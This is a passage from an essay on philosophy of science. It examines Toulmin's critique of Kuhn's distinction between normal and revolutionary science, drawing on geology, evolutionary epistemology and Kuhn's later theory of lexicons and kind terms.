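Toulmin supported the rest of his argument with an analogy from the study of rocks and fossils between 1825 and 1860. The French anatomist Georges Cuvier had observed sharp breaks in the record and attributed them to catastrophes. According to Toulmin, Cuvier thought these events too sudden and violent for any natural process to explain. The followers of James Hutton, including the young Charles Lyell, assumed instead that the forces now shaping the earth had always acted in the same way. Historians call the two camps *catastrophists* and *uniformitarians*.

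Each camp then moved towards the other. In 1835 Charles Darwin saw the effects of a great earthquake in Chile. Toulmin wrote that a single tremor had shifted strata by as much as twenty feet, and that this persuaded Lyell that past earthquakes might have been more violent than he had supposed. Darwin's journal gives smaller figures. The land around the Bay of Concepción rose two or three feet, and on the island of Santa María the ship's captain found rotting mussels still attached to rocks ten feet above the high-water mark.

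Meanwhile Louis Agassiz, who developed Cuvier's theory at Harvard, found that he needed more and more catastrophes, and smaller ones, to explain the evidence. Eventually there were so many small ones that they formed regular patterns, and geologists could no longer plausibly treat them as beyond natural explanation. Toulmin argued that the catastrophists had thereby destroyed their criterion for telling a catastrophe from a normal change, though they did not see this at first. He thought Kuhn had done the same by allowing small revolutions.

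Darwin argued from the Concepción earthquake that mountain chains form slowly. The earthquake was sudden and disastrous for the city's people, but it was only one of many small steps in the formation of the Andes. Toulmin wanted to treat small revolutions similarly, as the units that make up all scientific change, and he later developed this idea into an evolutionary theory of science.

The analogy holds only if Cuvier thought catastrophes were beyond natural explanation, and it is doubtful that he did. Rudwick, in *Georges Cuvier, Fossil Bones, and Geological Catastrophes*, describes them as occasional sudden physical events. Dresow (2026), in *Lyell, interrupted*, adds that virtually all of Lyell's contemporaries believed the laws of nature were constant. They disagreed about whether geological forces had always acted with the same intensity. Lyell's friend Roderick Murchison, for example,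 accepted that the laws were constant but thought that much more powerful causes had acted at intervals in the past. A natural explanation of catastrophes would not have threatened the views of a catastrophist like Murchison, who thought they differed from ordinary change in their violence.

### Tidal waves and erosion

Kuhn thought the analogy was good but that Toulmin had drawn the wrong lesson from it. Geologists had asked whether catastrophes had natural causes, and also whether sudden, destructive events played a major part in the earth's history. Kuhn wrote that the uniformitarians lost on the second question. Geologists ended up recognising two kinds of natural change, gradual and sudden. He added that nobody today treats tidal waves as special cases of erosion.

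"Lost" is a little strong. Dresow describes a merger, with leading geologists of the later nineteenth century drawing on both traditions. But a merger is enough to support Kuhn's point, because the new theories still included catastrophic floods as well as slow change.

A small tidal wave that erodes a coast may carry away less soil than a river does in a century. Geologists still distinguish the two by what sets the water moving. A movement of the sea floor may start the wave, while the river runs downhill. Two processes can therefore differ in kind even if their effects range continuously from small to large.

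In 1869 the biologist T. H. Huxley made a similar point about the geological debate. As Dresow recounts, he compared the earth to a clock, whose pendulum swings steadily while its hammer strikes only now and then. Even if someone rigged the hammer to set off a barrel of gunpowder at irregular times, the explosions would still result from a regular mechanism. Huxley imagined two schools of clock theorists, one studying the pendulum and the other the hammer. The comparison supports Kuhn, since the hammer still differs from the pendulum once people understand how it works. It also supports Toulmin's demand for an explanation, because knowing that the clock sometimes strikes is not enough to understand it.

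### Heaps and differences of degree

Toulmin's argument depends on inferring that if changes differ in degree, the distinction between them collapses. The ancient *sorites paradox*, named after the Greek word for a heap, shows how such an inference can go wrong. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. It follows that two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, nor eventually a million. If we instead start with a heap of a million grains and remove one at a time, the same reasoning implies that a single grain is a heap.

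According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), most philosophers who study vagueness think the sorites argument contains a mistake, though they disagree about where it is. Some believe that an exact number of grains makes a heap but that nobody can know it. Others believe that, for some numbers in between, there is no fact about whether they make a heap. Either way, a million grains make a heap and one grain does not. The *sorites fallacy* is to conclude that because no step in a series marks an obvious boundary, there is no difference between the ends.

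Toulmin argued that Kuhn's original criterion fitted no actual case, and he asked how large a conceptual mismatch must be to count as a revolution on Kuhn's new account. The question is reasonable, but people also talk about heaps without being able to say how many grains make one. Toulmin did not argue by adding one small change at a time, and he commits the fallacy only where he infers that, because conceptual changes differ in degree, nobody has any basis for telling normal change from revolutionary change.

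The heap example shows how a distinction can survive without a sharp boundary. Kuhn also wanted normal and revolutionary science to differ in kind, and the example does not show how they could, because a heap differs from a few grains only in degree. We can ask separately whether there are borderline cases, whether there are clear cases and whether different mechanisms are at work.

People kept asking Kuhn whether some development was normal or revolutionary, and he usually had to say that he didn't know. He blamed this partly on a lack of historical research and partly on questions that didn't specify a community. The discovery of oxygen was a revolution for chemists, but for most astronomers it was, like X-rays, only an addition to their knowledge. Specifying a community settles some doubtful cases, but Hertz's version of mechanics would remain borderline even for the physicists who used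 it.

If Toulmin has established only that borderline cases exist, then historians cannot sort every episode as normal or revolutionary, and Kuhn needs a criterion other than a complete breakdown of understanding. Historians can still use the distinction where it clearly applies.

There do seem to be clear cases. Kuhn contrasted oxygen with neon, whose discovery required chemists to give up nothing, because helium had already supplied the idea of an inert gas and a column for neon in the periodic table. He also contrasted Bohr's theory of the hydrogen spectrum with Arnold Sommerfeld's theory of its fine structure, the splitting of its lines into several lines very close together. Sommerfeld allowed Bohr's electron to follow ellipses and applied relativity to its motion. To a very good approximation, its energy is then

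*E* = −(*hcR*/*n*²)[1 + (*α*²/*n*²)(*n*/*k* − 3/4)].

Here *h* is Planck's constant, *R* is the constant in Balmer's formula, *n* numbers Bohr's orbits and *k*, a whole number from 1 to *n*, gives the shape of the ellipse. The part before the square brackets is Bohr's result. Because *α* is about 1/137, the correction is never more than about two parts in a hundred thousand. The work is normal science because a physicist who already accepted Bohr's orbits and relativity could adopt Sommerfeld's formula without abandoning anything, not because the correction is small. Bohr's theory, by contrast, required physicists to accept that an electron could circle a nucleus without radiating.

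Toulmin's own earlier work contains a similar contrast. *Toulmania '53* (Dresow, 2024) describes how his 1953 introduction to the philosophy of science compared physics to courses of bricks. Researchers usually question only the top course. Occasionally they have to alter a lower one, and everything built on it comes down, including concepts such as phlogiston. A wall can have many courses, so the depth of a change is a matter of degree, but replacing a top brick still differs in an important way from removing one that supports others.

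### Two outcomes or two processes

The question about mechanisms is the hardest for Kuhn. Extending a framework and replacing part of it are different outcomes, but he also needed to show that different processes produce them, as tidal waves and erosion are different processes. His book had offered one candidate for the revolutionary process, a crisis followed by extraordinary science. However, Bohr's atom began as a correction to a calculation, and astronomers saw no crisis in their own field before Newton.

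Geology offers an opposite example, in which much of the turmoil that Kuhn associated with a crisis did not lead to a new framework. Rudwick (2016), in *Constructive Controversy and the Growth of Knowledge*, describes a dispute that began in the 1830s, when Henry De la Beche reported finding fossils typical of the Coal formation in much older strata. Geologists relied on fossils to match strata from different regions, so the report threatened their basic method. They argued for about eight years, sometimes bitterly, and proposed many interpretations. About a dozen leading geologists eventually agreed on a solution that neither side had foreseen. They defined a new period in the earth's history, the Devonian, and went on using fossils as before.

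Rudwick, who was a palaeontologist before he became a historian, concludes that normal science is often more innovative than Kuhn allowed and revolutions less disruptive. He thinks this holds at least for sciences that mainly observe and classify, but is less confident about experimental and mathematical ones. This one controversy shows that prolonged disagreement and many rival interpretations are not enough to identify a separate revolutionary process, though it cannot show how common such cases are.

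Kuhn could reply that the controversy was one of his small revolutions. He would then have to say which basic commitment the geologists replaced. They changed their classification of the rocks but kept the method that had guided it, so the answer depends on whether the old classification was a basic commitment or only a result of the method.

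## Scientific change as variation and selection

Instead of asking how revolutions occur, Toulmin proposed asking where new scientific ideas come from and why a few of them last. Charles Darwin had explained the history of life by separating the origin of variations from their selection. Toulmin hoped that a similar theory would free historians from choosing between sudden revolutions and steady accumulation. Philosophers call such theories *evolutionary epistemology*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* explains that the name also covers research on how the capacity for knowledge evolved in animals. If one process of variation and selection produces all scientific change, the claim that normal and revolutionary science differ in kind must rest on something other than a difference in process.

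### Many variants and few survivors

In his London paper, Toulmin suggested treating Kuhn's small revolutions as units of variation, meaning proposals that might change a science. The theories accepted at any time give rise to many such proposals. Only a small fraction survive to join the ideas the next generation inherits, which become the starting point for another round.

Toulmin also separated three aspects of the process. The *amount* of innovation depends heavily on conditions outside the science, such as how many people have the opportunity to do original research. Its *direction* has both internal and external causes, because hypotheses can come from analogies remote from the problem. The profession largely sets the *selection criteria* itself, though Toulmin suspected that scientists could never exclude outside influences entirely. One historian can therefore attribute a surge of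 new theories to new funding, and another can attribute the success of the winning theory to the evidence, without contradicting each other.

Toulmin developed the theory in *Human Understanding* (1972), the first of three planned parts. Critical Rationalism doubts that he ever produced the other two. The theory concerns concepts, which cannot be true or false as statements can, as Toulmin pointed out in *Rationality and Scientific Discovery* (1974). He argued that a discipline can keep its identity while its concepts change, just as a species survives while all its members die and others replace them. Critical Rationalism's *Stephen Toulmin on Popper* (2018) quotes him as calling Popper's conjectures and refutations the ecological conditions under which variation and selection can produce effective change.

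### From circles to ellipses

The replacement of circular orbits in the seventeenth century can be described in Toulmin's terms. Few people around 1600 could do original work on the planets, because it required long series of accurate observations. Royal money affected the amount of innovation. The Danish crown paid for Tycho Brahe's observatory, and the emperor Rudolf II later employed Tycho and then Kepler in Prague.

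Kepler took the direction of his research partly from outside mathematical astronomy. He thought that a force from the sun drove the planets, and he drew on William Gilbert's work on magnetism to explain it. But he judged his models as an astronomer would, by how well they matched the positions Tycho had observed. He rejected an early model of Mars because it was wrong by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the apparent width of the moon. He then tried several shapes for the orbit before settling on the ellipse, which he published in 1609.

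Other astronomers then selected among the parts of his theory. In 1631 Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury pass in front of the sun. Kepler's tables had given its position to within a fraction of a degree, while older tables missed by several degrees. But astronomers found another part of the theory awkward to use, the law that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. To find a planet's position from this law, they had to solve

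*M* = *E* − *e* sin *E*.

Here *M* is the time since the planet was closest to the sun, expressed as an angle. *E* is an angle that determines the planet's position, and *e* measures how far the sun lies from the centre of the orbit. No simple formula gives *E* from *M*, so astronomers had to find *E* by successive approximation.

In the 1650s Seth Ward kept Kepler's ellipse but replaced his area law. In Ward's version, the planet moves at a constant angular rate as seen from the focus that the sun does not occupy. For Mars, Ward's rule never differs from Kepler's by more than about an eighth of a degree. Many astronomers accepted the ellipse well before they accepted the area law.

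This history fits Toulmin's theory better than it fits the wholesale claim, because astronomers accepted one part of a new theory while replacing another. It has less bearing on the kind claim, because a list of variants and survivors does not show how important it was to discard a commitment such as circular motion. Toulmin's scheme also explains little by itself. A historian has to cite the accuracy of the tables to explain why the ellipse survived, and could do so without mentioning evolution.

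### Campbell's blind trials

The psychologist Donald Campbell made a bolder claim than Toulmin, that *blind variation and selective retention* lay behind every real increase in knowledge, in perception as well as in science. In *Philosophy of Science and the Theory of Natural Selection*, Losee lists Campbell's three conditions for a blind trial: it must be independent of environmental conditions, success must be no more likely late in a series of trials than early, and no trial may correct a previous one.

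Campbell knew that scientists do not guess at random. They have a problem in mind and remember what has already failed. He argued that someone who discovers something new cannot have known in advance which guess would succeed.

Toulmin's theory does not require variation to be blind. In *Conceptual Revolutions in Science* (1967), he had already granted that new ideas in a well-organised field are less random than biological variations, because they usually grow out of the field's past. He thought the more drastic ideas were more likely to come from outside the field. People can often tell early on where an idea came from, so its origin could be an early hint that it is unusual. The hint would be unreliable, though, since Bohr's model of the atom grew out of a correction to a calculation in his own field.

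Losee considers Kepler's work on Mars a promising case for Campbell, but the details violate Campbell's third condition. If the circle has radius 1, *e* is about 0.0926 for Mars. Kepler tried an egg-shaped orbit that was narrower than the circle by about *e*², or 0.0086, on each side. The observations showed that this was roughly twice as much narrowing as he needed. An ellipse with the sun at one focus is narrower by

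1 − √(1 − *e*²) ≈ *e*²/2 ≈ 0.0043.

Kepler used the errors of the circular and egg-shaped orbits to work out that the true orbit lay midway between them, so his later trials were corrections of earlier ones. From these failures he knew how much to narrow the orbit, but not what mathematical form it should have. He reported then noticing by chance that 1.00429 was the secant of an angle he had been using, which put him on the way to the correct rule for the planet's distance from the sun.

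### Hull's lineages and research groups

In *Science as a Process* (1988), the philosopher of biology David Hull offered a general account of selection meant to cover both science and biological evolution, not just draw an analogy between them. *Replicators* pass on their structure, and *interactors* compete in ways that cause some replicators to spread more than others. In biology, genes are replicators, and organisms are the most familiar interactors. In science, according to Hull, the replicators are concepts and beliefs, and the interactors are individual scientists and research groups.

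Toulmin focused on how a profession judges competing concepts. Hull added scientists' competition for credit, which they earn when others use their work. This helped him explain why scientists argue so fiercely about who discovered something first, and why they punish fraud more effectively than most professions punish misconduct. Fabricated data can ruin the work of anyone who relies on them, so every user has a reason to object.

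Hull's main evidence came from disputes among biologists about how to classify organisms, which he followed for many years. *Pheneticists* grouped organisms by overall similarity, while *cladists* grouped them only by common ancestry. A crocodile looks more like a lizard than a bird, for example, but it shares a more recent ancestor with the bird. Hull described researchers who cooperated within their group and attacked the other group's work, often bitterly. He argued that the hostility was useful because rivals look for mistakes that allies miss.

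This is good evidence that competition can improve criticism, but weaker evidence for a general theory of selection. Anyone who knows that scientists want credit and depend on one another's results could predict much of the same behaviour without the concept of replicators.

In 1978 Hull and two colleagues also tested Max Planck's remark that a new theory triumphs because its opponents eventually die. They found that age accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in whether British scientists had accepted evolution by 1869. In Sulloway's sample of responses to relativity, age accounted for about 22 per cent. An idea can therefore spread through a scientific community much faster than a gene spreads through a population, because it can spread within a single generation.

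Hull identified theories by descent instead of content. Patrick Matthew published the principle of natural selection in 1831, but nobody took it up, so Hull excluded him from the lineage of Darwinism. He included later versions that descended from Darwin's work, even where they differed from it. This is a sensible way to trace influence, but it cannot identify revolutions. Lavoisier learned from chemists who believed in phlogiston, and a family tree connecting his work to theirs does not show that he rejected this basic belief.

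### Variants designed to succeed

The main objection to these theories is that scientists design new ideas to meet the standards by which others will judge them, whereas mutations do not arise because an organism needs them. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised this objection in *Is the Progress of Science Evolutionary?* (1973), his review of Toulmin's book. As Losee reports, Cohen thought that natural selection essentially involves two independent processes, one producing variations and the other sorting them, whereas in science the two are coupled. Thagard, in *Against Evolutionary Epistemology* (1980), likewise called the similarities between biological and scientific development superficial.

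In *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, Cziko defends Campbell by distinguishing having a goal from having foresight. A scientist looking for a material that superconducts at room temperature knows what she wants, but she doesn't know which material will work, or whether any will. Thomas Edison spent two years looking for a filament for his electric lamp and tried dozens of substances, including hair from a man's beard, before he succeeded with carbonised sewing thread in 1879.

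These examples show only that scientists cannot be sure of success. Scientists could still be more likely to think of a promising hypothesis than a useless one. Even Edison tried only materials that he could make into a filament.

Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, give a more elaborate defence, suggesting that much of the randomness in discovery is hidden. Scientists may reject bad ideas unconsciously, forget ideas they once considered, or later make up a good reason for a lucky guess. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described a similar illusion. A swindler tells half the people on a mailing list that a team will win and the other half that it will lose, then writes again only to those who received the correct prediction. After several rounds, the people still on the list think he can see the future.

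Stein and Lipton admit that hidden guessing alone could hardly have produced Kepler's laws, and add that scientists also use *heuristics*, rules that limit which hypotheses they consider. For example, a chemist puzzled by a compound will first look at explanations that worked for similar compounds. Stein and Lipton think that most of these rules came from earlier trial and error, and compare them to a half-formed wing that was useful for trapping insects before it was useful for flying. Campbell had made a similar suggestion. Losee asks whether blind guesses made by a scientist's ancestors can explain the scientist's own carefully chosen hypothesis.

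Baravalle and Vecchi (2016) argue that biological variation is itself often directed and influenced by the environment, so the contrast with science is smaller than those who raise the objection assume.

In *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, Kronfeldner (2009) distinguishes undirected variation from random variation. The results of a loaded die, for example, are not equally probable, but they are still undirected if the loading has nothing to do with what the player needs. Bias alone therefore does not make biological variation resemble a scientist's search for a solution. Kronfeldner rejects three ways of reconciling guided discovery with a Darwinian account because one makes the theory trivial, another confuses concepts, and the third appeals to hidden chaos without evidence. She concludes that the two sides mostly agree about the facts and differ over whether to describe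 them in Darwinian terms.

Toulmin and Hull accepted that scientific variation is guided and still thought the theory useful. They could do so because selection requires only that variants differ, that some of them spread more than others, and that their successors resemble them. But if scientists also improve an idea on purpose, selection is responsible for only part of the progress. An equation published by George Price in 1970 separates the two parts:

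Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Here *z* is some property of a variant, *w* is the number of copies or successors it leaves, and Δ*z* is the average change between a variant and its successors. Bars mark averages across the population. The first term measures the effect of some variants spreading more than others, and the second measures the effect of changes made in passing them on. Suppose half of a group of astronomers use tables with an average error of ten minutes of arc, and the other half use tables with an average error of six. If everyone adopts the better tables, the average error falls from eight to six. If the astronomers also revise those tables and cut the error to three, selection accounts for two minutes of the improvement and deliberate revision for the other three.

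The objection is therefore more serious for Campbell than for Toulmin. Campbell's theory has trouble if deliberate correction produces new knowledge, while Toulmin's can allow for any amount of it. However, Toulmin then has to explain how scientists come up with good ideas, and he cannot do that with an account of selection.

Cohen's second objection bears more directly on revolutions. A particular horse is an instance of its species, but the concept of force is part of a system of concepts that scientists use together, not an instance of physics. Hull could answer part of this, since he regarded organisms as parts of a lineage and not as instances of a type. The connections between concepts remain a difficulty for Toulmin, because scientists who change a concept on which many others depend may have to revise the others at the same time. His own early comparison of physics to a brick wall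 allowed for this.

### Whether evolution has to be gradual

Charles Darwin expected natural selection to work slowly, by accumulating many small changes. Losee therefore finds it inconsistent of Popper to appeal to Darwin while urging scientists to propose bold theories. A theory of science based on selection might seem to rule out revolutions.

Later biologists showed that selection does not have to proceed at a steady pace. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed *punctuated equilibrium*, the theory that most species change little for most of their existence and that most change occurs in short bursts when new species form. A small population becomes isolated at the edge of a species' range and changes relatively quickly. If its descendants later spread into the original territory, the fossils there show one form abruptly replacing another. The bursts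 are short by geological standards, but they can last tens of thousands of years, which is long enough for ordinary mutation and selection to act over many generations.

Selection can produce long stable periods broken by short bursts of change, though biologists disagree about how common this pattern is. Toulmin's theory is therefore compatible with the same pattern in science and cannot refute the succession claim by itself. It does weaken an argument for the kind claim, because a rapid change in what scientists believe does not show that an unusual process caused it.

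Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that one scientist in a thousand accepts a new theory and that the odds of acceptance double every year. After *t* years the proportion *p* who accept it is given by

*p*/(1 − *p*) = 2*ᵗ*/999.

About 110 scientists accept the theory after seven years, and about 890 accept it six years later. A historian would see a long quiet period followed by a rapid conversion, although the theory's advantage was the same throughout.

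In *The Pace of Modern Culture* (2020), Ben Lambert and colleagues compared rates of change in pop songs, novels, cars and the clinical literature with those in animal populations. The cultural products changed at rates similar to those of many animals, which counts against the common belief that modern culture evolves far faster than organisms do. The comparison does not settle whether medicine has had revolutions, because the average rate of change in a body of articles does not show whether doctors gave up a basic commitment or moved on to new topics.

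Punctuated equilibrium also does not fully answer Losee's complaint about Popper. Its bursts consist of many small steps, whereas a scientist can propose a theory that changes several basic concepts at once, as Einstein did in 1905. A large random mutation usually harms an organism because the altered part no longer works with the rest. Scientists can avoid this problem by adjusting the parts of a theory to one another before they publish it. Guided variation, which Cohen and Thagard cited as an objection to the evolutionary theory, therefore helps explain how science can change in larger steps than organisms usually do.

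## Kuhn's later account of revolutions

Toulmin treated small revolutions as variations, the raw material of scientific evolution. Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, agreed that science evolves but compared a revolution to the formation of a new species. By then he had also changed his test for a revolution from whether scientists had replaced a paradigm to whether they had changed the way they sort things into kinds.

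### Whether Kuhn retreated

Toulmin thought Kuhn had begun to weaken his position long before this. He took the 1962 book to mean that a revolution happened in a given field perhaps once in two hundred years. By 1965, he thought, Kuhn was describing smaller breaks that happened all the time. In *Reflections on my Critics*, Kuhn denied that he had changed his position. Toulmin had based part of his account on a contrast between the book and the 1961 paper on dogma, which he thought came first. Kuhn replied that he had written the paper after the book.

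The 1962 text supports Kuhn on the size of revolutions. He wrote there that Maxwell's equations were as revolutionary as Einstein's for the much smaller group of physicists they affected. He called it a fundamental thesis of the book that many less obvious episodes share the characteristics of the famous revolutions, and admitted that calling these episodes revolutions "strains customary usage".

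Kuhn counted the discovery of Uranus as a small revolution. At least seventeen times between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star where Uranus must have been. William Herschel, who had a better telescope, noticed that the object had a disc and announced that he had found a comet. Astronomers spent months trying to fit a comet's orbit to it before Anders Lexell suggested that it was a planet. Kuhn thought this minor change of paradigm helped astronomers find the asteroids quickly after 1801.

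Toulmin had a better case about the depth of revolutions. Kuhn wrote in 1962 that communication between the two sides is "inevitably partial", which is much weaker than the complete incomprehension Toulmin attributed to him. But Kuhn also wrote that the two sides work in different worlds, and he gave readers little help in reconciling the two statements.

Kuhn's view continued to change in his last years. When he died in 1996, he was writing a book called *The Plurality of Worlds*, whose surviving chapters appeared in 2022 in *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn*. Bojana Mladenović explains in her *Editor's Introduction* to that volume that he had come to distinguish how a revolution looks to its participants from how it looks to a historian centuries later. The participants share the same training and can always understand their opponents. They change their views a little at a time, justifying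 each change by beliefs that nobody is questioning at that moment. These changes accumulate, so the revolution looks sudden and complete only to the later historian.

This is close to what Toulmin had said about the physicists who lived through the arrival of relativity. Toulmin's charge that Kuhn had retreated fits Kuhn's work of the 1980s and 1990s better than the earlier work Toulmin was criticizing.

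### Revolutionary for whom

In his reply to Toulmin, Kuhn argued that nobody can say whether a development is normal or revolutionary without first asking for whom. He had already hinted at this in his 1962 book, where he compared small scientific revolutions to the Balkan revolutions of the early twentieth century, which outsiders could mistake for ordinary politics. In 1969 he said that if he were rewriting the book, he would begin with the structure of scientific communities.

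The communities Kuhn meant are specialties of perhaps a hundred people, and the name of a subject does not reliably identify them. Several communities have studied heat, sometimes at the same time, and in the early nineteenth century the French electricians formed a school that included almost none of the British ones. He expected historians to find that many episodes were revolutionary for no community, many others for a single small group, and a few for all of science.

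One person can also belong to two communities that an episode affects differently. To most astronomers, oxygen was only another gas, but Kuhn made an exception of Laplace, who also worked on chemistry and heat. The episode was a revolution for Laplace's work on heat, though he could have ignored it in his astronomy.

Whether a change is revolutionary can depend on the community without being a matter of degree. The same person is a citizen in one country and a foreigner in another, yet the line between citizens and foreigners may still be sharp. The criterion is therefore compatible with the claim that normal and revolutionary change differ in kind. It also explains some disagreements between historians, who may have been thinking of different communities.

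Applying the criterion takes a great deal of work. A historian has to know what a group was committed to before and after the change, and often how its members first reacted, so nobody can apply the criterion in advance. Historians had studied few episodes this closely, and Kuhn often could not say whether an episode was normal or revolutionary. He believed that the question would have answers precise enough for his purposes, but hardly anyone had begun the research that could show this.

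### Three discoveries about electric circuits

Toulmin had challenged Kuhn to distinguish extending a shared belief from reconstructing it. Kuhn first offered pairs of extreme cases. For example, Copernicus's astronomy was revolutionary, while the caloric theory of why air heats up when compressed was not. Kuhn thought such pairs taught little because the theories in each pair differed in too many other ways. He then turned to three discoveries about electric circuits, made within about twenty years of one another.

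In 1820 André-Marie Ampère separated two groups of effects that electricians had treated together. An electrometer can detect a *tension* between the unconnected ends of a battery, like the tension that rubbed amber produces. If a wire joins the ends, a compass needle near the wire turns. Ampère treated tension as the mark of an open circuit and current as the mark of a closed one. Kuhn considered this revolutionary, at least for the French electricians, because it divided what had been a single subject.

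Georg Ohm put the two parts back together. In 1826 he drove a steady current through copper wires of different lengths by keeping one junction between two metals in boiling water and another in ice. He measured the current by its pull on a magnetic needle and found that

*X* = *a*/(*b* + *x*).

Here *X* is the strength of the pull and *x* the length of the wire. The constant *a* depends on the difference in temperature, and *b* on the rest of the circuit. Ohm attributed the result to a tension that falls gradually along the closed circuit. Electricians who had learned from Ampère to treat tension and current separately had to combine them again.

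In 1840, James Joule put a coil of wire in water to measure the heat that a current produces, and arrived at the law *H* = *RI*². Heinrich Lenz found it independently. Kuhn classed the discovery as normal science because electricians already had the concepts they needed.

Ohm's law and Joule's law make a good comparison because Ohm's is no harder and needed no more elaborate apparatus. The two laws differ in what readers had to give up to accept them.

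But the comparison works only if each discovery counts as a separate episode. After studying heated wires, Joule measured how much work produces a given amount of heat, and his measurements helped establish the conservation of energy. Kuhn himself held that energy conservation could become part of science only after physicists rejected the caloric theory, in which heat is a fluid that cannot be created or destroyed. Joule's law was normal science in 1840, but it was also an early step in research that ended in a revolution.

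### Oxygen, argon and neon

Kuhn said that Lavoisier's discovery of oxygen was revolutionary, that Priestley's surely was not, and that the Swedish apothecary Carl Wilhelm Scheele's perhaps was not. All three had produced the same gas, but Lavoisier's discovery differed because it was inseparable from a new theory of burning and acids. The name "oxygen" means "acid-former", and chemists later found that some acids contain no oxygen. A discovery can therefore be revolutionary in Kuhn's sense even if part of the theory that made it revolutionary is wrong.

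He placed neon, which William Ramsay and Morris Travers found in 1898, at the other extreme. He said helium had prepared chemists for it, but argon was the first inert gas they isolated on earth, and its discovery was much less comfortable for them than neon's.

Lord Rayleigh had noticed that nitrogen taken from the air was about half a per cent denser than nitrogen made from chemicals. In 1894 he and Ramsay traced the difference to an unknown gas that would not combine with anything. The periodic table had no place for it, and its atomic weight of about 40 was slightly more than that of potassium, which ought to come after it. Dmitri Mendeleev, who had devised the table, suggested that the gas might be a form of nitrogen with three atoms to the molecule, but chemists eventually added a column to the table.

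Chemists gave up the expectation that every element forms compounds, but they kept the periodic table and nearly everything else. The discovery of argon therefore disrupted chemistry more than that of neon but less than that of oxygen. Kuhn's 1969 criterion does not settle whether the expectation was basic enough for its loss to count as a revolution. To settle that, he needed a better account of what makes a commitment basic.

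### Kinds and lexicons

Kuhn later looked to language for an account of revolutions. In his lecture "What Are Scientific Revolutions?", published in 1987, he described three episodes in which familiar words came to apply to different things. For Aristotle, "motion" included the growth of an acorn into an oak and a patient's return to health, as well as the fall of a stone.

The battery that Alessandro Volta described in 1800 was a pile of paired silver and zinc discs with wet cardboard between the pairs. Volta thought that the electricity came from each pair of touching metals and that the cardboard only connected one pair to the next. Later electricians held that a cell consists of two metals with a liquid between them, so they and Volta could divide the same pile in different places.

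The third example was Max Planck's theory of the radiation from hot bodies. Planck imagined tiny resonators in the walls of a heated box. At temperature *T*, a resonator of frequency *ν* has the average energy

*U* = *hν*/(e^(*hν*/*kT*) − 1),

where *h* and *k* are constants. Many physicists and historians believed that Planck had meant from the beginning that a resonator's energy could only be a whole number of steps of size *hν*. Kuhn argued that in 1900 Planck used the steps only for counting, as one might sort people into age groups, and that a resonator could have any energy within a step. On this reading, which historians still dispute, Planck adopted the stricter idea several years later, and the formula stayed the same while its meaning changed.

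Kuhn concluded that revolutionary changes are *holistic*, meaning that scientists cannot make them one piece at a time. For example, someone who moved only one of the divisions between cells in Volta's pile would be left with pieces that were not cells under either description.

In his 1990 lecture, Kuhn narrowed the idea to *kind terms*, which are roughly the words that can follow "a" or "an", such as "dog" or "planet". A community's structured vocabulary of such terms is its *lexicon*. Individual members of the community need not have identical lexicons. Two people may recognise swans by different features, as long as they sort the same birds together.

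Kuhn's main rule about lexicons was the *no-overlap principle*, under which two kinds may not share members unless one kind includes the other. An animal can be both a dog and a mammal, because all dogs are mammals, but nothing is both a dog and a cat. If people met a creature that seemed to be both, they could not just add a word for it. They would have to redesign part of their classification, as naturalists had to do for the platypus, a furry animal that has a beak and lays eggs.

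Incommensurability then becomes a limited failure of translation. Kuhn borrowed an example from the linguist John Lyons, who pointed out that French has no exact equivalent for "the cat sat on the mat". A French speaker can describe any particular mat as a *tapis*, a *paillasson* or a *carpette*, but none of these words covers all and only the things that English speakers call mats. The French speaker can still learn English. Kuhn thought that historians learn old scientific vocabularies in the same way and must then remember which language they are using.

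### Planets before and after Copernicus

Kuhn's clearest scientific example is the word "planet". Followers of Ptolemy used it for the seven bodies that wander among the fixed stars, while followers of Copernicus used it for the bodies that travel around the sun.

| Body | Before Copernicus | After Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | planets | planets |
| Sun | planet | star |
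| Moon | planet | satellite |
| Earth | not a heavenly body | planet |

The Ptolemaic and Copernican kinds called "planet" share five members. The Ptolemaic kind also contains the sun and the moon, and the Copernican kind also contains the earth. Since neither kind includes the other, one lexicon cannot contain both under the no-overlap principle. Kuhn inferred that a Ptolemaic astronomer could not state the Copernican claim that planets travel around the sun. An astronomer who used the same words would be making a different and absurd claim, since it would imply that the sun travels around itself.

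The example also shows what Kuhn meant by a holistic change. Suppose an astronomer tries to correct Ptolemy by saying only that the sun is not a planet. If "planet" means "wanderer", this is false, because the sun moves through the zodiac every year. To make it true, the astronomer has to change what counts as a planet, and then the earth and the moon have to change categories too.

A Ptolemaic astronomer could object that a list would be enough. The astronomer could say, and fully understand, that Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn and the earth all travel around the sun. Kuhn's best answer is that a list does not cover new cases. No one could tell from the list whether Uranus belongs on it, whereas an astronomer who has learned the Copernican kind knows what to look for.

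Astronomers also had an intermediate option. In 1588 Tycho Brahe published a system in which the five planets circle the sun, while the sun and the moon circle the earth. This system separated the five planets from the sun and moon without making the earth a planet. Many competent astronomers accepted it for decades, although Kuhn described the change to Copernicus's system as all or nothing. Kuhn could reply that the most important boundary was still sharp, because the earth is a planet in Copernicus's system but not in Tycho's.

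### Testing the lexical criterion

This criterion makes the claim that normal and revolutionary science differ in kind more definite. The test is now whether scientists can fit a discovery in by adding to their classification or have to move things they had already classified, regardless of the discovery's size.

By this test, the discovery of argon was normal science despite the trouble it caused, because chemists added a new kind of element that overlapped with none of the others. The discovery of X-rays was also normal science, because they were another kind of radiation. So was the discovery of Uranus, which was a new member of an old kind. Two of the discoveries that Kuhn had cited in 1969 to show that he had always cared about small revolutions therefore do not count as revolutions under the test he later adopted.

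By contrast, the introduction of the Devonian period, which settled the controversy that Rudwick studied, was a revolution by Kuhn's test because the new kind overlapped two old divisions. It brought together rocks that geologists had previously assigned to separate divisions. Some were among the ancient strata of Devon, and others belonged to the Old Red Sandstone, which many geologists had grouped with the Coal formation. Yet the geologists understood one another throughout and kept their old method.

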